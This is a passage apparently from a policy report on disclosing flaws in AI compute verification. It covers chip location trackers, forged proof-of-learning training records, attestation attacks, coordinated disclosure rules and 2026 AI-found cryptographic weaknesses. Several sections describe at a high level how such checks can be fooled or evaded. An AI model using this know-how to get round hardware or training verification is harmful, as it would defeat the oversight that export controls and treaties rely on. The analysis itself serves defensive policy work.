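Smugglers already suspected that some shipments contained trackers. People in the resale trade told Reuters that they routinely looked for trackers in diverted servers. Prosecutors had brought a case against two Chinese nationals earlier that month, and a court filing in it quoted one alleged conspirator warning another to look carefully for a tracker. The existence of trackers was therefore not much of a secret among the people the authorities most wanted to catch, although they did not know which shipments contained one.

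Investigators can keep that second fact secret after the first becomes public. A tax office does the same when it announces random audits but not whose returns it will check. Suppose investigators put trackers in 5 of every 100 suspicious shipments. If no smuggler has heard of trackers, those five may lead to arrests, but the other 95 smugglers feel no extra risk. If smugglers have heard of trackers and think a quarter of shipments contain one, some will give up and others will spend time and money searching for them. Investigators then make fewer arrests but deter some smuggling.

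That exchange can favour the authorities, because fear of being caught deters smugglers even when it is exaggerated. The fear may not last, though, because a reseller who opens hundreds of servers and finds very few trackers will lower his estimate of the risk.

It is difficult to judge how much the secrecy achieved, because nobody outside the investigations can tell how many cases the trackers helped to build or how many diversions they missed. The Reuters report probably changed little for experienced smugglers, who were already searching for trackers. It may have warned newcomers, and may also have frightened some of them off.

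The report had a clearer effect on the politics of tracking. Xinhua, China's state news agency, responded with a commentary accusing the United States of turning the chip trade into surveillance. Chinese officials had already raised doubts about NVIDIA's chips, and the report gave them a real example to cite. The trackers were in shipments, not in the chips' own circuitry, but that distinction may not reassure a worried customer. American officials met similar distrust in the 1990s with the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access.

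Secret trackers can undermine the public method. Timed checks work best if honest customers accept them, run the software and answer the challenges. A customer who has read about hidden trackers has more reason to wonder what else the software does. NVIDIA could ease some of that worry by letting outsiders examine the software, but investigators cannot let outsiders examine a tracker without making it useless.

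### Who hears that a check has failed

A location check fails when it can't confirm where a particular chip is, or when someone discovers that the check itself can be fooled. The drafts of the Chip Security Act deal mainly with the first kind of failure, and later drafts are less strict about it.

The original Senate text, published by the U.S. Congress in 2025, would have given Commerce 180 days to require licence holders to tell the head of BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place. Such a duty can discourage exporters from checking where their chips are, because they only have to report what they learn.

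The House committee's version of March 2026 fixed this. As Rehman quotes it, Commerce must issue a rule that "includes" a duty to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. A failed check alone triggers the duty, which also covers evidence of tampering. But the deadline grew from 180 days to a year. Huizenga's June amendment keeps the same trigger, but the rule only "may include" the duty. If that wording survives in the defence bill, Commerce could require location checks on exported chips without requiring anyone to report failures.

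Both 2026 versions would allow a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism before reporting. Some delay is sensible because network faults could often make a chip respond late even if it hasn't been diverted. But the delay also gives an evader longer to move the chips or prepare an explanation, so it matters a great deal whether Commerce allows two days or two months.

It is also unclear who should make the report. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them might be the smuggler. CSET recommends that one body both know where each chip is supposed to be and report when it is not there. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. CSET also recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

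These arrangements would not help an academic who discovers a general weakness but knows of no missing chip. BIS accepts industry tips and voluntary self-disclosures from exporters, but both are for reporting violations. The reporting clause in the June amendment covers a mechanism's failure to clear a particular product. It does not mention flaws demonstrated in a laboratory, and it names only BIS as a recipient.

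The academic could report the flaw to NVIDIA instead. Like other large makers, the company has a product-security team that handles such reports and coordinates their publication with a fix. For a bug in Fleet Intelligence, this would often be the quickest way to get a patch. But security teams exist to protect customers, and some of these customers are suspects. They would learn from a routine security notice that the check had been weak, and perhaps for how long, before BIS had decided which past results to distrust. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that NVIDIA was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the government. That promise sets out no procedure and does not settle whether NVIDIA would tell BIS before its customers.

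The June amendment contains the beginnings of a disclosure policy. Two years after the act became law, and annually for the next three years, Commerce would have to assess how vulnerable the checks were to tampering and estimate the cost of defeating them at scale. Its reports to Congress would be unclassified but could include a classified annex. If used well, they would let the public learn regularly how strong the checks were, while the details of how to defeat them stayed in the annex.

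It is harder to decide whether the cost estimate should be published or put in the annex, a choice the amendment leaves to Commerce. If Commerce found that defeating a check cost $500 a chip, and smugglers made $10,000 on each one, lawmakers would need to know that the check was deterring almost nobody. But smugglers would also learn from a published figure that the attempt was worth making. The estimate would also be of little use for a flaw found next month if it arrived two years later.

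Commerce might also have trouble fixing the flaws it finds. The amendment doesn't direct it to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the chips. If a flaw were in the hardware, the practical response would be more inspections, which BIS can begin only if someone tells it about the flaw. For now, a researcher who found such a flaw would do best to tell BIS and NVIDIA at the same time, and to ask NVIDIA to delay notifying customers until BIS had inspectors ready.

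## Training proofs and open designs: finding flaws before anything is deployed

A researcher who finds a flaw in a working location check has to consider the inspectors who rely on the check and the smugglers who might exploit the flaw. Publishing flaws in a check that no one has deployed should do little harm, because nobody is relying on it or trying to evade it yet. The best-documented example of such a check is proof-of-learning, a method for showing how someone trained a model.

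### Proof-of-learning

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and the file does not reveal who trained it or how. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer keep a record that would:

1. During training, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and notes which data went into each interval.
2. A verifier picks some of the intervals, loads the weights saved at the start of each and repeats the training steps.
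3. If the result is close enough to the weights saved at the end, the interval passes. An exact match is too much to ask, because AI chips introduce small random differences.

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning for two uses. The owner of a stolen model could prove in a dispute that he had trained it, and a company that farmed out training to other people's machines could check that they had done the work. In both cases the verifier is honest and the cheat wants to avoid the computation that training requires, so the scheme is secure if faking a record takes at least as much computation as training honestly. Jia and colleagues argued that it does, from theory and from experiments with several kinds of forgery. Despite the scheme's name, they did not prove mathematically that forgery with less computation was impossible.

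A treaty inspector could use a similar record to check a declared training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2023 proposal for "training transcripts", which also consist of weights saved during training.

Papers from 2022 and 2023 showed that a cheat could fake a proof-of-learning record for much less than the cost of training. Zhang and colleagues, an outside group, published first. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) followed, with all seven of the method's original designers among its co-authors. This second group accepted the outsiders' conclusion but could not reproduce some of the evidence for it, and found that the weakness was worse than the outsiders had realised. They published everything at once, including their code. No court or regulator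 appears to have been relying on the method, so nobody needed an embargo.

The designers withdrew the claim about cost. They also concluded that nobody could currently prove such a method robust, because a proof would require solving open problems about how training behaves. They found gaps in the theory behind the method's other use, showing who had a model first, but no practical forgery. The 2021 paper had favoured releasing the training data publicly, but the new paper recommended that trainers commit to their data with a cryptographic fingerprint, show the data privately to the verifier, and timestamp the record.

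Publishing the details mattered here because it let the designers test the attack themselves. They learned which criticisms were correct and that the real problem was more fundamental. If Zhang and colleagues had issued only a warning, the designers could have replied that the attack worked only against weak settings, which was partly true. In the attestation case, by contrast, the makers had the details months before the public did.

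### What later designs promise

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, cite the forgeries and build in the kind of commitment that Fang and colleagues recommended. Their system lets scientists check one another's models. After each pass through the data, the trainer posts a fingerprint of the saved weights to a public ledger. Only then does a random draw decide which segments of the run the verifier will repeat. If the trainer has fabricated a fraction *s* of the segments and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

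1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

If a trainer fabricates a tenth of the segments and the verifier checks 30 at random, the chance of checking at least one fabricated segment is about 96 per cent. If the trainer knew in advance which 30 the verifier would check, he could do those honestly and the chance would be zero.

Nguyen and colleagues list the kinds of cheating they consider, assume that the verifying scientist follows the rules, and acknowledge that their statistical screening cannot recognise a wholly fabricated run, which only the repeated segments can expose. They tested the system on models with at most 500,000 parameters, which are tiny by commercial standards. It wrongly rejected up to 4.4 per cent of honest runs. That rate is tolerable among scientists, but a treaty body using the system could wrongly accuse up to about one in 23 honest trainers.

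Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, assume a more capable cheat, who controls the training software, data and storage and colludes with the program that writes the record. They tested their method on language models of up to two billion parameters, where it slowed training by at most 19 per cent. Their formal guarantee assumes cryptographically secure attestation, but the practical version relies on scrambled software that they assume the trainer cannot forge or alter. They openly label this an engineering assumption, but a state that owns the machines and has years to study the software is the party most likely to break it.

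*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* addresses a narrower question. It offers raw evidence of what declared chips did, and explicitly leaves out hidden chips and whether a declared job was allowed. Cankaya considers a wider range of threats. He assumes that each government is colluding with all its domestic companies, and that the verifier may be trying to steal secrets while the prover tries to cheat. The 2021 paper assumed an honest verifier.

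Cankaya's system also covers inference, the everyday running of a trained model. He argues that if the prover logs a few details of how the chips processed each job, the verifier can reproduce the output exactly, so there is no need to decide how close a match is acceptable. By his calculation, 3,000 random checks without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.1 per cent of the declared jobs were false, whether there were a million jobs or a billion. This assumes that checking a false job always reveals that it is false, an assumption that failed for proof-of-learning.

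It is hard to say how much of this caution comes from the earlier failure. *SciCheck* shows its direct influence, but the other designers had their own reasons to be careful, including the broken attestations of 2025.

### Why publish the design

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals its design, as long as the key stays secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later summarized this as "the enemy knows the system." Relying on a hidden design for protection, as American officials did with the Clipper chip's algorithm, is called security by obscurity.

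Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that obscurity makes an attacker's job harder, since he first has to work out what he is attacking. They object to depending on it, because designers who expect nobody to look become overconfident, and outsiders get no chance to warn them about flaws that exist whether or not anyone has published an attack.

Keeping a design secret offers especially weak protection in compute verification because the equipment sits in the prover's building. A state that wants to know how a monitoring device works can take one apart, and can build a copy from what it learns. The party most likely to attack the device would then know its design, even if almost no one else did.

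Rival states also have a reason to insist on openness besides finding bugs, since no government would accept a security device from a rival if it might contain a backdoor for spying or sabotage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security system for AI chips called flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and the rest of the data centre, check the chip's work against agreed rules and sign statements about it. A sealed enclosure would wipe the secret keys if anyone broke in. To address the risk of backdoors, the paper calls for the design to be "fully open source and auditable", with experts from the other side reviewing each decision and taking sample devices apart to compare them with the documents.

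A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), explains that the guarantee processor could be simple enough to publish without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. The enclosure is harder to publish. At the time of the report, only four devices on sale had the top rating under FIPS-140, the certification standard for this kind of hardware, and their makers had published little about how they resist tampering. The report attributes this to the norms of hardware security, where obscurity is common and attackers have a bigger advantage than in cryptography. An enclosure's layout is part of what protects it, so publishing the layout helps attackers more than publishing a cipher whose key stays secret.

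Publishing a chip's design also doesn't prove that the chip in the rack matches it. Cankaya points out that researchers have altered chips in ways that are nearly impossible to see with an electron microscope. States that jointly inspect nuclear equipment have the same difficulty with electronics. In his system, each side uses its own processors, so only very simple parts, such as the glass splitters that copy a light signal, have to be open to inspection by both. That seems the more realistic plan for the next few years, since it requires openness only for parts that an inspector can check.

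### Finding enough critics

Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will read it. Hall and colleagues cite the security specialist Bruce Schneier's point that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. Compute verification has few expert readers, compared with thousands for the main internet protocols, and Cankaya lists a shortage of people among the things holding the field back.

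Cankaya's June 2026 draft included questions for experts and was partly an attempt to recruit some. Readers objected in public comments that training would be much harder to repeat exactly than inference, and that AI inspectors might raise too many false alarms. Cankaya said in the same discussion that it probably made sense to start with inference and to audit finished models until training checks were ready. Changing the order of work takes almost no effort at the draft stage.

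O'Gara and colleagues were more systematic. Their report came out of an August 2024 workshop for hardware security academics and machine-learning and policy researchers. It lists possible attacks and unanswered questions for each of four proposed mechanisms, including location checks and chips that need a licence to run. Evaders can learn from such lists where to look, but designers get them years before any mechanism is deployed.

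Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI, issued a call offering between $2 million and $10 million to pay for work on verification hardware, including attempts to break it. It wanted testers either to find vulnerabilities or to show that there were none, in a way that would convince observers without technical training. It suggested competitions between builders and attackers as one approach.

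The second of those goals is much harder than the first. One successful attack proves that a device has a flaw, but a failed one shows only that these testers did not succeed with this budget. A state could spend more on a single attack than the whole call was worth. A diplomat who hears that a device "survived testing" would need to know who tested it, for how long and with what access. Otherwise, the result could create the same false confidence as secrecy.

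Longview also required anyone testing a new mechanism to work closely with its developers, so the people who could fix a flaw would normally hear of it first. But Longview was particularly interested in flaws that makers can fix only in the next generation of chips. It wanted testers to look for them in leading chips such as NVIDIA's H100, which are already in data centres around the world. Publishing full details of such a flaw would raise the same problem as the attestation attacks of 2025.

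### What can stay secret

Hall and colleagues stress that Kerckhoffs's principle does not require disclosing every detail. A verifier can publish how a check works and still keep secret its keys and the list of jobs it plans to re-run. These secrets are safer to depend on than a hidden design because they are quick to replace. A verifier can draw a new list the same afternoon the old one leaks, while the maker of a secret chip design may need years to replace it after a leak.

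*SciCheck* goes further by drawing the sample only after the trainer has committed to the record, so there is no list to steal beforehand, even from the verifier. Cankaya's system works similarly, and it also lets the verifier recheck the data behind the fingerprints with better software later, as long as the prover keeps that data. A cheat therefore has to evade checks that do not exist yet, since repairing a flaw in 2030 could expose a violation from 2028. This deters cheating only if the penalty would still hurt two years later.

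Evaders can rehearse on replicas even if the samples are secret, and replicas are cheaper to build if the system uses off-the-shelf parts, as Cankaya's does. A published design probably helps a state less than it helps a smaller company or a reseller that could not have worked it out alone. Public testing helps against both, since they then have to find a flaw the testers missed.

Publishing early findings also carries a risk because, as Longview's call notes, many proposed mechanisms share building blocks. A chip that needs a licence to run, for instance, depends on secure storage for a key and on a start-up process that accepts only approved software. An attack on a prototype may therefore work against a commercial chip that uses the same component, or against a verification system that somebody builds five years later without having read the paper.

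Even so, it is better to look for flaws before launch, when they can be fixed by changing the design. Fixing one afterwards could mean waiting years for new chips to replace the old ones. The main precaution is to check whether any affected component is already in use. If one is, the finder should treat the flaw as one in a deployed product and tell whoever can repair or replace the component before publishing.

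## How software flaws are disclosed: deadlines, embargoes and who is told first

Coordinated disclosure comes from the software industry, where vendors and the people who find flaws in their products argued for two decades about how long a flaw should stay secret, who should be told first, and what should happen if the vendor does nothing. The resulting rules work fairly well for browsers and phones, but less well when the parties who need to know are rivals, or when the flaw is in mathematics that no vendor owns.

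### How deadlines replaced secrecy

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted much of the early internet. The US Defense Department responded by funding CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers reported flaws there in confidence. CERT/CC passed them to the vendors and generally published nothing until a patch was ready, so a vendor could ignore a flaw for months.

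Frustration with this arrangement led to the Bugtraq mailing list, which began in 1993. Subscribers posted full details of flaws, often with working attack code. Defenders of full disclosure argued that attackers already traded flaws among themselves, so secrecy mainly kept honest administrators ignorant, and that vendors repaired flaws faster once the public knew. Vendors replied that each post helped attackers who could never have found the flaw alone. In 2001 Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy".

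By then CERT/CC had moved towards a compromise. In October 2000 it announced on Bugtraq that it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, complained to Government Technology that the delay helped "the bad guys", who didn't need 45 days, but he conceded that CERT/CC could not satisfy both camps. Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, attributed the change to younger staff who had grown up with full disclosure.

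People first called the compromise "responsible disclosure", which annoyed researchers because it implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. Microsoft switched to "coordinated disclosure" in 2010, and most of the industry followed. Governments now recommend the practice too, and in July 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, listed new joint guidance on setting up a coordinated disclosure programme.

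### What the rules require

The international standard for vendors is ISO/IEC 29147, which first appeared in 2014. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work inside the company. Together they describe a process that runs roughly like this:

1. The vendor publishes an address for reports and a policy on how it will handle them.
2. A finder sends a report. The vendor acknowledges it and keeps the finder informed.
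3. The vendor reproduces the flaw, works out which products it affects, and contacts other companies if the faulty component is theirs or they use it too.
4. The vendor develops and tests a fix or a workaround.
5. The vendor releases the fix with an advisory that tells users whether the flaw affects them and what to do.

The standard sets no deadline, so finders and coordinators set their own. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range.

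CERT/CC has kept its 45-day deadline. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier or later publication in special cases, such as active exploitation, an especially serious threat, or a flaw that requires a change to an established standard. CERT/CC has the final say over its own publication, but finders may disclose whenever they like.

Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to find flaws in anyone's software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. According to Google Project Zero (2019), if the vendor releases a fix before the deadline, the team waits 30 days after the fix so that users can install it. Suppose the team reports a flaw on 1 March. If the vendor releases a fix on 10 April, the team publishes the details on 10 May. If the fix comes on 25 May, just inside the deadline, the team publishes on 24 June. If there is no fix, it publishes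 on 30 May. A vendor that only just meets the deadline therefore gets almost four weeks more secrecy than one that misses it.

In July 2025 Google Project Zero added an earlier step to its disclosure process on a trial basis. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now announces that it has done so. Its public list, *Reporting Transparency*, gives the recipient, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details or indication of how serious each flaw is. One entry records a flaw in Apple's Image Frameworks, reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The list was last updated on 3 November.

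Willis (2025), announcing the trial for Project Zero, explained that fixes are often delayed as they pass from one company to another. A chip maker may repair its driver, but the repair protects nobody until the phone makers that use the chip build it into their own updates. An early notice gives phone makers a reason to ask the chip maker about the fix. SecurityWeek's *Google Project Zero Tackles Upstream Patch Gap With New Policy* reported that the change was not expected to affect exploitation. That is plausible when the notice discloses only that a large product has a flaw somewhere. A notice about a location check would reveal more, because the check does only one thing.

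### Governments that want to hear first

A government needs flaws in its own software fixed, but its intelligence agencies may want to use the same flaws against other countries. In the United States, officials weigh these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a new, unpublished flaw submits it to a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies, with the NSA as secretariat. The board compares the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement with the harm to users who stay exposed. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. If the board decides to withhold it, the decision is reviewed every year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through this process in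 2023, but did not say how many the government withheld.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. It would probably cover an ordinary software flaw in chip attestation, but agencies could disagree about whether to disclose it. The Commerce Department, which has a seat on the board, would want the flaw repaired so that BIS could trust the chips' reports, while an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret and use it to get into foreign servers that rely on the same protection.

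Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The same regulations forbid anyone to disclose unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Cary and Del Rosso's 2023 Atlantic Council report, *Sleight of Hand*, traced how reports sent to the ministry can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In late 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer told the Apache Software Foundation about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the government in time.

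The European Union's rule is narrower. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Before the law passed, security experts objected that a government database of unpatched flaws would attract spies and tempt the governments that held it to exploit the flaws themselves. Limiting the duty to exploited flaws reduces that risk, because at least one attacker already knows about each flaw in the database.

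The 24-hour limit would also not cover most verification flaws. It starts when the manufacturer learns that someone is exploiting a flaw, and an owner who uses one to fool an inspector does not tell the manufacturer.

### Meltdown and Spectre: whom to tell when customers are rivals

On 1 June 2017 Project Zero told Intel, AMD and the chip designer Arm about the flaws later named Meltdown and Spectre, which could let one program read another's data on most modern processors. Academic groups found the same flaws independently. No single company could fix them, because the fixes involved processor firmware, operating systems and browsers. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, and Project Zero let its 90-day deadline pass. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux, whose code is public, and partly worked out why they were being made. The companies therefore published on 3 January,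 ending the embargo six days early, after 216 days.

The companies had to choose whom to tell during those seven months. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2018 that Intel had told a small group of customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. US officials learned of the flaws from the news. Intel later told Congress that it had planned to brief US officials before the agreed date and had not known of anyone exploiting the flaws. At a Senate hearing that July, senators complained that the Chinese government had probably known about the flaws before the US government did.

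Intel's choice is easy to defend on technical grounds. Alibaba runs one of the world's largest clouds, and Lenovo sells a large share of the world's computers, so they could protect far more machines than a government office could. No public evidence shows that either company passed the information on or that anyone misused it. But a senator worried about espionage wants to know which government could have obtained the list of flaws, and that can't be determined from a patching schedule.

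Leaving people out also caused practical problems. CERT/CC, which existed to coordinate this kind of disclosure, was not in the group. It first publicly advised replacing the processor, then soon changed its advice to installing updates. Smaller cloud companies had to begin work on the day of publication, months after their largest competitors had started preparing.

A similar embargo would be harder to arrange now because China has introduced its reporting duty since 2017. A server maker that sells in China and learns of a flaw in the chips inside its products would probably have to inform the ministry within 48 hours, long before a patch was ready. A researcher who finds a flaw in a verification chip should assume that anything they tell a Chinese vendor will reach the Chinese government. American vendors have no equivalent general duty, though Anthropic and OpenAI took their most sensitive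 findings of 2026 to the US government first.

### Flaws in the mathematics of encryption, 2026

Three disclosures in the second half of 2026 tested the rules on flaws that AI models had found in cryptographic methods. The finders used a different form of disclosure in each case, mostly because of who depended on the method at the time.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to be post-quantum, meaning able to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one researcher working with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June. On 28 July it published the full details with demonstration code and notified the public mailing list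 of NIST, the US standards agency that ran the competition. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Qtonic Quantum, which writes a newsletter on post-quantum security, counted 17 hours between publication and withdrawal, but pointed out that the designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics.

Nobody was using HAWK, so full publication carried little risk, as with the forged training records that researchers published in 2022. Anthropic recognised that this was the easy case. In its post, it asked what researchers should do if a model broke a system in real use, and said academics, governments and industry would have to answer that together, which they had about four months to do.

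In the second case, Anthropic shared results on lattice cryptography with a few outside cryptographers on 16 November. Several of NIST's new post-quantum standards are based on this mathematics. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers, one describing a new quantum attack and three supporting the security of lattice systems. The same day the cryptographers, writing as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They judged that the attack would need vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already far from feasible, and advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. Three days later, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the standards.

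The advance review let readers learn of the result and its severity at the same time, but it didn't prevent two weeks of rumours. An embargo that outsiders know about can cause some of the alarm it is supposed to prevent. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that people on social media falsely claimed that someone had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. One cryptographer posted that he had seen a "very significant" result, but said it did not concern RSA.

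CIRG also asked AI companies to share what they had tried without success, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. Disclosure rules normally cover only flaws. A verifier would benefit from the same kind of report, because knowing how much effort went into a failed attack gives some idea of how far to trust a check. An evader would mostly learn which attacks are not worth trying.

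### A warning without method

In the third case, on 2 December, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, noted that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

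The agencies' first messages were hard to reconcile. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the NSA describing "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, since a flaw may endanger state secrets for years before it endangers a bank account. But readers could not tell whether the agencies meant this or whether the warning simply referred to the lattice papers from two days earlier.

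On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

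The finders identified themselves on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly reported them to the US government. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

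The case for withholding the method is strong here. No vendor can patch a weakness in the mathematics, so everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them. Before the warning, a presidential order had given US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems to new encryption, and until 2035 to move the rest. A 90-day deadline would expire long before most users were safe. Adversaries are also collecting encrypted data to read later, and new encryption won't protect the data they already hold.

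Even so, people could act on the warning. The replacement standards existed, and Whitehouse said they already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. Users can migrate without knowing why the old method is weak. Others also seem likely to find the weakness, since the two companies found it separately within a few months. Without the warning, users would have kept to the old timetable while others worked it out.

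But a warning helps attackers a little even without the method, because they then know that a search will succeed. In Anthropic's work on a weakened version of AES, another standard cipher, the model gave up in the first runs, describing the problem as too well studied to yield anything. It made progress only after a researcher insisted that it keep looking. News that a flaw exists could similarly persuade a human team to spend its budget on looking for it, and naming the algorithm would narrow the search.

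Withholding the name also caused problems. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, called the NSA's guidance unclear and directed readers to several outside attempts to interpret it. Specialists soon began inferring the affected methods from which ones the agency told people to remove. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared as investors tried to make sense of the news. Soghoian fears that a rushed migration will cause outages that proper planning would have avoided. The urgency surprised Schneier because the replacement algorithms are relatively new. Users who cannot learn how weak the old method is have no good way to compare its risk with that of the new one.

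The agencies could have avoided much of this confusion by saying on 2 December that the discoveries were separate from the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards. Neither fact would have helped an attacker much, and the public had both within three days. Whether the government should name the algorithms is harder to decide, and nobody outside the small group that knows the details can judge it well. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. No public evidence shows whether it did, but some people will doubt a warning from an agency that could have had a reason to stay silent.

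### What changes when the user is a suspect

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a vendor can repair the flaw. That is mostly true for Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's location software, but it was not for the 2025 attestation attacks, where the chip makers declined to attempt a repair. A flaw in a treaty's inspection procedure might have no vendor, since the two governments would have to renegotiate the procedure. The closest precedent is CERT/CC's exception for flaws that require a change to a standard, which does not specify how long disclosure can be delayed.

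For verification flaws, a deadline also puts pressure on the wrong party. Project Zero can threaten Apple with publication because Apple's customers will be angry if Apple has done nothing. If a chip maker ignores a flaw in a verification feature, publication mostly hurts the verifier, since many of the maker's customers won't mind the flaw and a few will welcome it. A finder who wants to pressure the maker would do better to tell a regulator who can refuse export licences for the chip until the maker repairs it.

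The 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing a patch don't help if the owner doesn't want it. Unlike an ordinary software company, a verifier can make the update compulsory and reject reports from chips with old firmware. This works if the chip's attestation is still sound, for example when the flaw is in a location tool. If the flaw is in the attestation, the verifier cannot rely on the chip's report that it has the update, and someone has to inspect the chip in person.

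The verifier therefore needs to hear about a flaw before the owners do, which for export controls means telling BIS first. When rival states are verifying each other, telling either government first gives it an advantage. Telling both at once is fair, but it gives neither a head start on repairs.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends three measures that could handle part of this problem. They are a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected company. The centre matters because a flaw in one company's model is often present in a competitor's too, and verification mechanisms that share components often share flaws in the same way.

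*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell et al., 2024) proposes extending disclosure beyond security bugs to cases where a model fails to do what its documentation promises, with an independent panel to settle disputes between the finder and the developer. In 2025 Intel and AMD could dismiss the attestation attacks by calling them out of scope. Such a panel could have asked instead whether the product was fit for the uses that customers and governments had in mind, although it could not have made the companies fix anything.

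Neither proposal assumes that the developer wants to cheat, or that the coordinator answers to two hostile governments. CIRG could be a model for adapting them. Its members saw the lattice results two weeks early and then published a judgement of how serious they were. A panel with experts from both sides of a treaty could do the same for a verification flaw, and ask for extra inspections in both countries without revealing how to exploit the flaw. Its members would have to keep that secret from their own governments, which would be hard for anyone with a security clearance or family at home. Under the 2021 regulations, Chinese researchers probably could not send an unpublished flaw to a foreign-run panel, so the treaty would have to exempt such reports.

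## What attackers do with published flaws: the evidence

Every disclosure deadline depends on a guess about what attackers will do with the published flaw. If attackers ignore most published flaws, publishing early does little harm. If they are waiting for the details, it can do a great deal of harm, and if they already knew about the flaw, publication mainly helps the people they were attacking. Researchers have been trying to replace this guess with measurements for more than twenty years. Nearly all their data concern ordinary software, where attacks leave traces on victims' machines that researchers can count.

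### Attacks before and after publication

A honeypot is a computer set up only to be attacked, so any traffic that reaches it is suspicious. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used records from 14 honeypots over nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted the attempts to exploit each one. During a given week, some flaws were still secret, some were public without a patch, and the rest were public with one.

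The researchers compared each flaw with itself over time and used flaws that were still secret as a control group. Publishing a flaw without a patch added about 0.74 attacks per machine per day. Releasing a patch for an already public flaw removed about 0.48. Publishing a flaw and its patch together added 0.25, which is small enough to be chance. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication without a patch but 16 days after publication with one, probably because attackers can see from a patch exactly which part of the program was wrong.

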